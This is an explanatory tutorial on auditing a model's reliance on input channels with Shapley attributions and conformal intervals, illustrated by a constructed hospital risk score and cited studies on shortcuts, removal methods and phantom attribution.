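# Auditing which input channels a model relies on with Shapley attributions and conformal intervals

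## What the audit asks, and how Shapley values and conformal intervals work

Many deployed prediction models combine several kinds of input. A hospital's risk model may take a chest X-ray, a few blood results, a database field naming the clinic and a free-text note. An auditor wants to know which of these the model's outputs depend on. To find out, the auditor groups the inputs into input channels and treats each channel as one unit. All the pixels of a scan can form one channel, and so can a single database field.

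One proposal for this audit combines Shapley values with conformal prediction. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a result among the parties that jointly produced it. Here it gives each channel a score for each input. Conformal prediction, from statistics, gives a range that contains the score for a new input with a stated probability, whatever the distribution of the data. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) combined the two in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* for scores that explain a model's uncertainty, and the same construction works for scores that explain its prediction.

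### Three questions about one channel

Suppose the hospital's model estimates the risk of pneumonia, and the auditor suspects that it relies on the clinic field. If one clinic sends mostly very sick patients, its name predicts pneumonia in the training data. A model that has learned this will misjudge risk once that clinic's patients change. A shortcut is a cue like this one, which predicts the target in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere.

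*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) collects earlier findings that diagnostic models can exploit the site where a chest X-ray was taken, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, chest drains, and the markers that tell left from right. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a model on sorting normal from abnormal chest X-rays and found that one of the top concepts behind its answers was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and EKG leads. Doctors attach such leads to patients they already suspect of being ill, so the model was partly relying on the doctors' judgment. *RoentMod* (2025) adds that devices of this kind are often easier to spot than the disease and can affect predictions more.

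The auditor has the finished model and can run it on any input, but the question "does it depend on the clinic field?" still has at least three readings. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes them by what would have to be true for the channel to be irrelevant under each.

This audit concerns reliance. A model relies on a channel if its output changes when the channel's content changes and everything else stays fixed. Raskutti and colleagues call a channel irrelevant in this sense when some function g of the other channels alone gives the same output as the model f at every possible input. This definition depends only on the fixed model, not on the true diagnosis or on how often any input occurs.

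A different question is whether accuracy depends on the channel. To answer it, Raskutti and colleagues compare the lowest expected error that any model in a chosen family can reach with and without the channel. Clinical researchers usually ask this question. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, points out that they tend to justify an added data source by showing that the combined model discriminates better than a single-source model, and cites a review of 97 studies in which the combined model did better in 91% of cases. But that comparison involves two separate models, so it doesn't show how much either model's output would change if someone swapped the scan and left the rest of the record alone.

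An auditor can also ask whether the channel carries information about the target, but must specify whether that means information on its own or information beyond what the other channels supply. These can differ completely. For example, suppose two inputs are independent fair coin flips and the target is 1 exactly when they differ (the "exclusive or", XOR). Neither flip alone helps predict the target, but once one flip is known, the other determines it.

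Information can be present in a model without the model relying on it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations to see what information can be decoded. Even when a probe decodes a feature with perfect accuracy, the model may ignore that feature altogether.

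These audit questions can have very different answers when an input is duplicated. Raskutti and colleagues take two inputs that are always equal to each other and to the outcome, and the model f = ½X₁ + ½X₂. X₁ adds no information once X₂ is known, so a model built on X₂ alone could be equally accurate. Yet f(0, 0) = 0 while f(2, 0) = 1, so this model does rely on X₁. An auditor who asked only about added information, or about the best achievable accuracy, would miss that reliance, even though X₁ carries half the model's weight. The input (2, 0) never occurs in data where the two copies always agree, but the model's behaviour there matters if one copy can fail, as database fields do.

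### The Shapley value

The obvious way to test for reliance is to switch off one channel at a time and see what changes. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) does this for an intensive-care model. It masks one type of input when the model runs, without retraining, and records how performance and the model's internal routing weights shift.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, gave a small example where masking one channel at a time fails. Their model outputs 1 if at least one of its two channels is 1 (logical OR), and both channels are 1 in the input. Masking either channel alone leaves the output at 1 because the other suffices, so both appear irrelevant to an output they jointly produced. Štrumbelj and Kononenko addressed this by considering every subset of channels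 and combining the results with the Shapley value.

The calculation starts from a value function v, a rule that says what the model's output is worth when only some channels are present. For a set S of channels, v(S) is commonly the model's average output when the channels in S keep their actual content and something else fills the absent ones; what to fill them with is a choice that changes the results. With n channels in the set N, the attribution of channel j is

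$$\varphi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in value when channel j is added to a set S that doesn't contain it. The fraction is the probability that exactly the channels in S come before j when all n channels are added in random order. The attribution is therefore the average change in value from adding channel j, over all possible orders.

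For the OR model, let an absent channel count as 0. Then v(∅) = 0, and v is 1 for the first channel alone, for the second alone, and for both. If the first channel arrives first, it raises the value from 0 to 1; if it arrives second, it changes nothing. Both orders have weight one half:

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½.

By the same arithmetic, φ₂ = ½. Štrumbelj and Kononenko get 1/8 for each channel on this input because they fill an absent channel with 0 or 1 equally often. With both channels absent, the model then outputs 1 three quarters of the time, so the two attributions sum to only 1 − ¾ = ¼.

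Even in this toy case, an attribution and a test of reliance give different results. At the input (1, 1), changing either channel alone does not change the output, yet each channel receives an attribution of one half because it affects the output when the other channel is absent. Whether that credit is useful depends on what the auditor wants to know.

The appeal of the formula is that it is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

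- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the value with all channels present minus the value with none.
- Symmetry: two channels that make the same difference to every set of the others get equal attributions.
- Null player: a channel that never changes the value, whichever others are present, gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each channel's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two.

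Under the null-player axiom, a channel that contributes nothing gets zero, but the converse does not hold. As Raskutti and colleagues stress, a channel that does contribute can also get zero, because positive and negative changes can cancel. This happens with XOR at the input (1, 1), where the output is 0. If an absent channel again counts as 0, the first channel raises the value from 0 to 1 when it arrives first and lowers it from 1 to 0 when it arrives second, so its attribution is ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0. The second channel's attribution is also zero, even though flipping either channel flips the output.

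The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The sum for one feature includes half of all subsets, a number that Watson and colleagues put at over 500 billion for 40 features. Analysts of large models therefore sample subsets. An auditor with a handful of channels can evaluate every subset, since three channels have only eight.

### Ranks, exchangeability and conformal intervals

Shapley values come with no threshold for deciding which channels to report. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height receive attributions of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, and considers which of them a clinician should hear about. Reporting only the largest leaves out a lot, while reporting every positive one explains little about the decision. One response is to examine how a channel's attribution varies between patients and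 find the range where most values fall. Split conformal prediction is one way to choose that range.

Conformal intervals were originally used to put error bars on predictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the procedure. An analyst fits a model on one part of the data and sets the rest aside as a calibration set. Suppose the model predicts how many days a patient will stay, and the calibration set has 99 patients. The analyst sorts the model's errors on these patients by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 2.1 days. For a new patient, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 2.1 days.

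This interval contains the true stay with probability at least 90%. The new patient's unknown error and the 99 known ones make 100 errors in total. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the others in advance, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties). It is therefore among the lowest 90 with probability 90/100, in which case it is no larger than 2.1. In general, for n calibration values and a permitted failure rate α, the analyst takes the value with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

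If the model is terrible, its errors will be large and the interval wide, but the ranks behave as before. The argument also doesn't depend on what the sorted numbers represent, so an auditor can sort a channel's attributions instead of prediction errors, as Watson and colleagues do.

The precise form of "nothing distinguishes the new patient in advance" is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration inputs and the new input in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite list. The argument therefore doesn't require independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary values that are (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability 3/8 each and (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each. The values are dependent because they tend to differ, but they are still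 exchangeable because swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution.

Exchangeability of the data is also sufficient. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that even the usual requirement that the score treat all data points alike only simplifies the computation. In an audit, the data can be laid out as a table with a row for each patient and a column for each channel. Exchangeability restricts only how the rows relate to one another, so the columns can be correlated to any degree. A change over time would break the condition, for instance if the hospital collected the calibration set before it bought a new scanner and the new patient came after.

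The 90% is an average over all inputs, which the technical literature calls marginal coverage. Intervals can reach it while missing the true value for most rare patients, as long as they contain it for nearly all routine ones.

The same ranks can be used for a hypothesis test. A null hypothesis is the claim of "no difference" or "no effect" being tested. A p-value is a number computed from the data. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower, and the same rule holds for every threshold between 0 and 1. Here the null hypothesis is that the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 others, and the p-value is the share of all 100 errors that are at least as large as the new patient's. If two of the calibration errors exceed the new patient's, the p-value is 3/100. The conformal interval contains exactly the outcomes for which this p-value is above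 α, here 0.10.

A p-value applies only to the null hypothesis being tested, and the three readings of "depends" lead to different null hypotheses. The standard one in statistics is that a feature adds no information about the observed outcome once the other features are known. Teneggi and colleagues instead test a fixed model on a single patient, asking, for example, whether the distribution of the model's response changes when age is added to a known blood pressure and weight. Rejecting one of these hypotheses does not show whether the other is true.

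### Faithfulness

An interval describes how attributions vary, but not whether they are faithful to the model. Attributions are faithful if they correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. If each attribution in the OR example is read as the expected drop in output when its channel is set to 0, the attributions correctly predict a drop of 1 when both channels are switched off. They also predict a drop of ½ when only one is switched off, but in that case the output doesn't change. The same attributions can therefore be faithful to one intervention and not to another, so anyone who claims that attributions are faithful has to specify which interventions the claim covers.

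Madsen and colleagues build this into their definition. They require agreement, meaning that the predicted and observed changes match within a stated tolerance for a stated family of interventions. They also require validity, meaning that the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs. Otherwise, they argue, the observed change may reflect how the model extrapolates to inputs unlike any in its training data. The duplicated-input model has this problem at (2, 0). Validity is hard for an outside auditor to meet, because most hospital models were never trained on records with one channel replaced, and the auditor cannot retrain them.

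*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several other definitions of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Some researchers remove the features with the largest attributions and measure how far the prediction drops, or keep only those features and measure what is lost. Others check that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and at a reference point. Shapley values automatically pass a sum check of this kind because of the efficiency axiom, so passing it is no evidence in their favour. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that three existing criteria disagree. Calling attributions "faithful" therefore means little without saying which test they passed.

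### The hospital example

With a real model, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, which makes it hard to see whether an audit has found it. A constructed model avoids the problem. Let a hospital's risk score be

f = 2A + B,

with three input channels in the record:

- A, a lab value
- B, a site tag that identifies where the hospital saw the patient
- C, a score taken from the clinical note, which the model receives but never reads

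A, B and C each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A and C have a correlation of 0.8, as they might if doctors write their notes with the lab result in front of them. B is independent of both. A real site tag would be a category, but using a normal distribution keeps the arithmetic short.

The formula already shows how much the model relies on each channel. With the other channels held fixed, raising A by one unit raises the output by 2, raising B by one unit raises it by 1, and changing C has no effect. C is still informative, since someone who sees only the note can account for 64% of the variance in the lab value (0.8 squared). The formula doesn't show whether B is a shortcut. That depends on why the site tag predicted illness in the training data, and on whether that reason still holds where the hospital uses the model.

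## Choosing the channels and deciding what it means to remove one

An auditor of a real model has no formula like f = 2A + B and must work from the model's outputs. The auditor must first decide which inputs form one channel, what scale to measure the output on, and what to substitute for an absent channel. The last decision usually has the largest effect. In the hospital example, it determines whether the note, which the model never uses, gets any credit.

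### Grouping inputs into channels

A useful channel is an input that someone could replace or withhold as a unit. For example, a hospital can stop sending a scan or blank out the clinic field, but it can't act on a finding that the model relies on one pixel of the scan.

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied a model that predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The study grouped the model's inputs into six channels: MRI measurements, an amyloid PET scan, cerebrospinal fluid markers, a genotype, cognitive test scores and demographics. Each subset includes or excludes a channel as a whole.

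A set of n channels has 2ⁿ subsets, so three channels need 8 evaluations, Kamalov's six need 64, and ten need 1,024. The auditor needs more model runs if they fill each gap with many replacements and average the outputs. With 200 replacements per subset, three channels take about 1,600 runs per patient and ten take about 205,000.

Whether that is practical depends on the model. Delaunay (2026, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*) timed the calculation on "decision models", language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Explaining one input with 512 subsets of its words took 13 to 54 seconds on the five fastest models and 290 seconds on a slower one. These subsets were a sample, because a text usually has far too many words to test every subset. The resulting word rankings had a correlation of 0.86 with rankings from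 1,024 subsets. An audit with only a few channels can test every subset, which avoids this sampling error.

Some researchers start from small pieces instead and add them up. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, studied six speech recognition models that combine sound with video of the speaker's lips. They estimated a Shapley value for every audio and video token (a small piece of the signal as the model represents it) and reported the share that belonged to audio:

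$$\text{audio share}=\frac{\sum_{\text{audio tokens}}|\varphi|}{\sum_{\text{all tokens}}|\varphi|}.$$

Even when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech, the audio share was still 38 to 46%.

This share adds up the sizes of individual token attributions, so it does not measure the attribution of the audio channel as a whole. If one audio token raises the output by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, together they add 0.6 to the numerator, although replacing the whole track might change nothing. The audio and video shares also have to add up to one, so a 40% share can reflect a large effect or a tiny one. Cappellazzo and colleagues also ran a more direct test on clean recordings. Dropping all the video tokens barely changed the error rate, while dropping all the audio tokens raised it by one to two orders of magnitude in most of the models.

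Even without the absolute values, the attributions of a channel's pieces may not add up to the attribution of the whole channel. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three inputs are all present and 0 otherwise. Taken separately, each input gets 1/3. If the auditor merges two of them into one channel, there are only two players and each gets 1/2, so the pair's total falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Someone who regroups inputs after seeing the results can therefore shrink or inflate a channel's credit, which is a good reason to fix the grouping beforehand.

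### Probabilities or log-odds

If the model is a classifier, the auditor can measure its output as a probability p or as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The two scales rank patients identically but give different attributions, especially when p is near 0 or 1, where a large change in log-odds is a small change in probability. In Delaunay's illustration, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

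The same thing happens in the hospital example if f is read as log-odds. Take a patient with A = 2 and B = 1, and let an absent channel count as 0. On the log-odds scale, the Shapley attributions are 4 for the lab value and 1 for the site tag. On the probability scale, they are about 0.37 and 0.12. Removing only the site tag lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.982, and an auditor who looked only at that drop might conclude that the site tag hardly matters.

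Delaunay tested which scale works better when the right answer is known. The inputs were routine clinical notes, and the question to the model included an artificial rule, such as classifying the case as immediate if the note contains the code word "saffron". Some rules required any one of several code words (OR), and others required two together (AND). For pairs among the five top-ranked words, Delaunay computed an interaction score, which is negative when two words are redundant and positive when each needs the other.

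Log-odds recovered OR rules more often than probabilities did, in 97.5% of cases against 87.7% with two code words and in 96.3% against 82.5% with three. Probabilities did better on AND rules, recovering the rule in 100% of cases against 91.1% for log-odds. Under an OR rule, one code word is enough to bring the probability near its ceiling, so the true pair is hard to tell from the background. Under an AND rule, removing either word sends the probability close to 0, where trivial differences in probability produce large swings in log-odds.

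On ordinary text, Delaunay found no consistent benefit from log-odds. Nor did they help on a general-purpose language model whose outputs saturated just as much, so saturation can't be the whole explanation. For two candidate channels a and b, a cheap check needs only four evaluations:

v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅).

A negative result suggests redundancy, and a positive one suggests joint dependence. In Delaunay's tests, the sign was correct in 98 to 100% of cases.

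The choice of scale can depend on the audit. If doctors act on the probability, attributions in probability are easier for them to use. Log-odds are also worth considering when most outputs are near 0 or 1. The audit has to state the scale in its results, since "the site tag contributed 1" means little without it. The calculations below use the hospital's score f without transforming it.

### Four ways to fill the gap

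Let x be the patient's record, S the set of channels that are present and S̄ the set of absent ones.

**Marginal removal** fills the absent channels with draws that ignore the present ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The auditor keeps the patient's own content for the channels in S, fills in the other channels from a randomly chosen background record, runs the model, and averages the output over many such records. If two channels are absent, both replacements come from the same background record, so they fit each other but may not fit the patient. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) also writes this value as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" means that someone sets the channels to these values rather than observing them. The value therefore measures how the output responds to the content set in S, regardless of what usually accompanies that content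 in the other channels.

**Conditional removal** uses only replacements that are plausible given the channels still present:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Here the auditor estimates what output to expect from the model given only the channels in S, and to do so must model how the channels vary together. *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), offers several samplers for this. The Gaussian sampler is fast but handles only continuous data, so it would not work with an actual site code. Samplers based on decision trees can handle mixed data, though some need more computation. If one of the channels is an X-ray, the auditor would need a sampler that generates plausible X-rays for a given lab value.

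**Refitting** sets the deployed model aside and trains a new model f_S for each subset:

$$v(S)=f_S(x_S).$$

This shows what the channels can contribute to predicting the target. It is expensive, since ten channels need 1,024 models, and many analysts only compare the full model with one that lacks a single channel. For a loss L, such as squared error, this "leave-one-covariate-out" importance is

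$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr].$$

Burk and colleagues distinguish a channel's importance to one fitted model, to the learning algorithm that produces such models, and to the true relationship in the data. Refitting measures a channel's importance to the algorithm or the data, not to the model the hospital has installed.

**A fixed reference value** r is the cheapest option, with one run per subset:

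$$v(S)=f(x_S,r_{\bar S}).$$

The attributions describe how the output differs from what it would be at the reference. Cappellazzo and colleagues set absent tokens to 0. Delaunay deleted absent words and also tried replacing them with a mask placeholder. The placeholder made the explanations less faithful, apparently because it was unfamiliar to the models. The choice of reference can also hide a channel completely, because a channel gets an attribution of zero when a patient's value equals the reference, however strongly the model relies on that channel.

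### The hospital example under each

Under marginal removal, an absent channel contributes nothing on average, because all three channels average 0. Including A always adds 2A to the value and including B always adds B, whatever else is present, while including C never changes it. The attributions are therefore 2A, B and 0, which match the model's formula.

Conditional removal changes this because the note carries information about the lab value. Given C, the expected value of A is 0.8C. B is independent of the other two and enters the formula as a separate term, so it gets B as before, and what remains is a game between A and C over the term 2A:

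- With neither present, the value is 0.
- With only A present, it is 2A.
- With only C present, it is 2 × 0.8C = 1.6C.
- With both present, it is 2A, since C adds nothing once A is known.

Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

φ_A = ½(2A − 0) + ½(2A − 1.6C) = 2A − 0.8C

φ_C = ½(1.6C − 0) + ½(2A − 2A) = 0.8C.

The note gets an attribution of 0.8C, although the model never uses it. All of this credit comes from the ordering in which C is added before A and stands in for the missing lab value. The lab value's attribution falls by the same amount, so for a patient with an average lab result (A = 0) and a worrying note (C = 1) it is −0.8, even though 2A contributes nothing to the score.

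Refitting gives the note credit for a similar reason. Suppose the target is 2A + B plus random noise. A model given only C will learn to predict 1.6C, because C predicts A and A drives the target. With enough data and squared error as the loss, the refitted models reproduce the four values above, so C's attribution is again 0.8C.

But if the target depended only on B, refitted models would learn to ignore A and C, while the deployed model would still add 2A to every score. An auditor who used refitting would therefore miss the reliance they were looking for. The table gives the attributions for a patient with A = 2, B = 1 and C = 1.

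| How absent channels are handled | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional removal | 3.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Refitting, target 2A + B + noise | 3.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Refitting, target B + noise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed reference of 0 for every channel | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The simpler leave-one-out comparison gives different results again. When the target is 2A + B plus noise, leaving out C does not reduce accuracy, because the model still has A. Leaving out A raises the mean squared error by only 1.44, because C makes up for most of the loss, while leaving out both A and C raises it by 4.

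*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports a simulation with almost the same set-up: two features with a correlation of 0.8, three independent ones, and a model that doubles the first feature and adds the third. The paper measures importance over the whole population, as the average reduction in squared error when guessing the model's output from the available features. The second feature, which the model doesn't read, has an importance of 1.28 under conditional removal and exactly 0 under marginal removal. Across 60 simulated datasets of 500 records, this feature was statistically significant in every dataset with the conditional method and in 5% of them with the marginal method.

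### The dispute over marginal and conditional removal

Researchers disagree about which of these results is wrong. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the debate, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that conditional removal confuses association with causation, and recommended marginal removal for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management, because marginal removal evaluates the model at points that never occur in real data, so it can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

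In the hospital example, these points can be far from the data. A patient with a lab value of A = 2 would normally have a note score around 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Marginal removal of C ignores this and may substitute a score of −2 from another patient's record, which is six standard deviations below the expected score.

The strange pairing of A and C is harmless for f = 2A + B, because the model ignores C. It matters if a model behaves oddly on such records, for example by adding 10 to the score whenever A and C differ by more than 3. About two real patients in a million would meet that condition, compared with about 3% of the records that combine one patient's lab value with another's note. Marginal attributions would therefore include the effect of a rule that almost never applies in the clinic.

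Under this audit's definition, the second model relies on the note because changing the note can change the output. Someone who wants to explain the scores of actual patients may reasonably find this unhelpful, but someone who worries about notes filed under the wrong patient would want to know about the rule. The disagreement is partly about which of these situations matters.

A developer might also try to evade the audit. Delaunay cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can hide a classifier's biased behaviour from methods that query it with unnatural inputs. An auditor who suspects such evasion has another reason not to rely on marginal queries alone.

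Conditional removal can make a model appear to use a channel that it never receives, which would be a serious error if that channel were, say, the patient's ethnicity. It can also make a real shortcut look weaker. If the site tag were correlated with other channels, some of its credit would go to them, just as part of the lab value's credit went to the note.

The dependence between channels also has to be estimated, and errors in that estimate affect the attributions. In one of Gnasso's simulations, the sampler assumed the wrong form of dependence between two features, and the resulting importance estimates were 0.11 too low for one and 0.09 too high for the other.

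Gnasso defends conditional removal but does not present it as the only valid choice, and argues that the two methods estimate different quantities, which seems right. But Gnasso goes too far in saying the conditional result describes "model-internal feature use", because in the simulation conditional removal credits a feature the model does not use. Watson and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner and mention a third view, that the value function should include known causal relationships.

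One compromise is to replace only the channel being tested, using a value drawn to be plausible given all the others, and run the fixed model on the result. Burk and colleagues include this method as conditional feature importance. It assigns zero importance to the unread note, because the lab value stays in place, and it avoids the strange combinations. But it fails on the duplicated input from the previous section. If two fields always agree, the only plausible replacement for one is the value it already has, so the output never changes and the method assigns no importance to either field.

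Merging the correlated channels also resolves the disagreement between marginal and conditional removal. Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for a cluster whose correlations are about 0.9 or higher, where the conditional estimates become unreliable. If the hospital's auditor merges A and C, the combined channel gets 2A under both methods, but the audit can no longer show whether the model relies on the lab value or the note.

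### Channels that were missing from the start

So far the auditor has removed channels from a complete record, but real records often have gaps, which the hospital's software fills before the model runs. An attribution method then treats the filled-in values like any other input. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution, meaning credit for a channel that nobody measured in that patient.

To measure the phantom share, Kamalov masked every combination of the four costly channels (MRI, PET, spinal fluid and genotype) in the complete records of 307 patients. For each masked record, the phantom share is the sum of the absolute attributions of the masked channels divided by the sum for all six channels. Kamalov compared five ways of handling the gaps, and computed the attributions once against the prediction for an average patient and once against a background sample of real patients.

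| What the model receives for a missing channel | Phantom share, average-patient reference | Phantom share, background sample |
|---|---|---|
| The training average | 0% | 17.8% |
| Repeated estimates from the observed channels | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| A learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Nothing (the channel's token is dropped) | 19.0% | 13.1% |
| The training average plus a "missing" flag | 11.8% | 11.7% |

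The 0% is an artefact of using the same value as both filler and reference. Swapping one for the other changes nothing, so the attribution is zero whatever the model does with that channel. Measured against the background sample, the same strategy has a phantom share of 17.8%.

The problem grows with the number of missing channels. Measured against the background sample, the phantom share ranged from 5 to 10% with one channel missing and from 28 to 45% with all four missing. All five strategies predicted dementia about equally well, so the problem could not be detected from their accuracy.

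Some of this credit may not be an error. Kamalov points out that a model may respond to a missing test, which can be informative when doctors decide whom to test. This explanation is less convincing for the models in the study, though, because they were trained on complete records, and the versions with placeholders or dropped tokens had channels removed only at random.

Kamalov's results support adding a missingness flag and using a background sample as the reference. The flag reduced the phantom share but did not eliminate it. Telling whoever writes up the results which channels were missing also helps. When three open-weight language models turned the attributions into reports for doctors, naming the missing channels in the prompt reduced the rate at which the models cited those channels as evidence, from 2.1% to 0.1%.

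The auditor also has to decide where the model begins. Suppose a patient in the hospital example has no lab result, and the software estimates it from the note as 0.8C. If C = 1, the model receives a lab value of 0.8, and marginal removal gives the lab channel an attribution of 1.6, even though no blood test produced that value. This is correct for f, which did receive 0.8. But for patients like this one, the software and the model together compute 1.6C + B, so the system as a whole does rely on the note. An auditor who runs the whole system on these patients, with B and C as the only channels, will attribute the full 1.6 to the note.

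### Matching the removal to the claim

The wording of the claim determines most of these choices. To claim that the deployed model relies on a channel, the auditor needs to hold that model fixed and either remove the channel marginally or replace it directly. If the replacements produce implausible records, the auditor should check whether the result depends on those records. To claim that a channel carries information about the target, the auditor needs to refit the model, while a claim that it carries information about the model's output requires conditional removal.

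Raskutti and colleagues warn against using methods interchangeably, or benchmarking them against one another, unless they test for the same kind of irrelevance. The note's marginal attribution of 0 and its conditional attribution of 0.8C are both correct, and the difference is not evidence that either method has failed. The hospital wants to know whether its scores would change if the site tag did, so its audit should use the marginal attributions, which are 2A, B and 0.

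## Computing a conformal interval for a channel's attribution

With a real model, the auditor has one attribution value for each patient and channel, rather than formulas for the attributions. Watson and colleagues' procedure turns each channel's values into an interval.

### The procedure

Watson and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Split the data into two equal halves.
2. Fit the model on one half and then leave it unchanged.
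3. Compute the channel's attribution for every input in the other half, which is the calibration set.
4. Sort these attributions from smallest to largest and take two of them as the ends of the interval.

For m calibration inputs and a permitted failure rate α, the ends are the attributions with ranks

$$\ell=\Bigl\lceil (m+1)\,\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\Bigr\rceil \qquad\text{and}\qquad u=\Bigl\lceil (m+1)\bigl(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\bigr)\Bigr\rceil,$$

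where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 calibration inputs and a 90% target, 200 × 0.05 = 10 and 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the interval runs from the 10th smallest attribution to the 190th.

An auditor usually receives a model that is already trained, so all the auditor's records can go into the calibration set, provided the developer didn't train on them. Models tend to fit their training records more closely than new ones, so the attributions for the two may also differ.

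The auditor must also choose the channel groups, the output scale, the removal method and the background data before looking at the calibration attributions. In an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, an analyst chooses between two prediction models by comparing their errors on the calibration set, which invalidates the coverage guarantee. An auditor who tries five background samples and reports the narrowest interval loses the guarantee for the same reason.

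A standard normal variable falls between −1.645 and 1.645 with probability 90%, so in the hospital example the marginal interval should be near [−3.29, 3.29] for the lab value and [−1.645, 1.645] for the site tag. The note's interval is exactly [0, 0]. With 199 patients, each end would typically be off by about 0.3 for the lab value and 0.15 for the site tag.

### Proof by ranks

Watson and colleagues state in Theorem 5.1 that if all inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the interval contains the attribution of a new input with probability at least 1 − α. If the attributions also have a continuous distribution, this probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

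The patients are exchangeable, and the same function computes each attribution from a patient's record, so the new patient's attribution and the 199 calibration attributions are exchangeable too. If no two of these 200 numbers are equal, the new patient's attribution is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200.

The new attribution lies above the 10th smallest calibration attribution if at least 10 of them are smaller, so its rank must be 11 or higher. It lies below the 190th if at most 189 are smaller, so its rank must be 190 or lower. Ranks 11 to 190 are 180 of the 200 possible ranks, so the coverage is exactly 90%. In general, an interval from the ℓth to the uth smallest of m calibration attributions has coverage (u − ℓ)/(m + 1).

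Ties can only raise the coverage, because the interval includes its endpoints. The note is the extreme case, since its attributions are all 0 and the interval [0, 0] contains them all.

The printed rule is slightly off because it rounds the lower rank up. With 100 calibration inputs, 101 × 0.05 = 5.05 and 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which round up to 6 and 96. The interval covers 90 of the 101 ranks, or 89.1%, which is less than the theorem guarantees. Rounding the lower rank down to 5 raises the coverage to 91 of 101 ranks, or 90.1%. A two-sided construction in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* has the same effect as rounding down, because it finds the lower end by flipping all the signs and applying the rule for the upper end. The shortfall is always less than 1/(m + 1), so it hardly matters with thousands of inputs, but rounding down has almost no downside.

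The method needs at least 19 calibration inputs to give a finite 90% interval, because with fewer the lower rank rounds down to 0. With exactly 19, the interval runs from the smallest attribution to the largest.

The 90% also applies to one channel at a time. If an auditor has ten channels and wants a 90% probability that all ten intervals hold at once, it is safe to use 99% for each, since the ten failure probabilities then add up to at most 10%. This requires at least 199 calibration inputs, and with exactly 199 the ends of each interval are again the smallest and largest attributions.

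### Coverage for one calibration set

The 90% is an average over the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn. Once the auditor has drawn one, the interval is fixed and may contain the attributions of 88% or 92% of future patients.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes how coverage varies across calibration sets for intervals with a single calibrated end. If the data are independent and have no ties, coverage follows a beta distribution. With 30 calibration values and a 90% target, coverage falls below 85% for about 15% of calibration sets and below 80% for about 4%.

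A two-sided interval also has beta-distributed coverage. For the 10th and 190th of 199 values, the distribution is Beta(180, 20), which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{201}}\approx 0.021.$$

So coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across calibration sets, and it falls below 85% for just under 2% of them. With 799 calibration inputs, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

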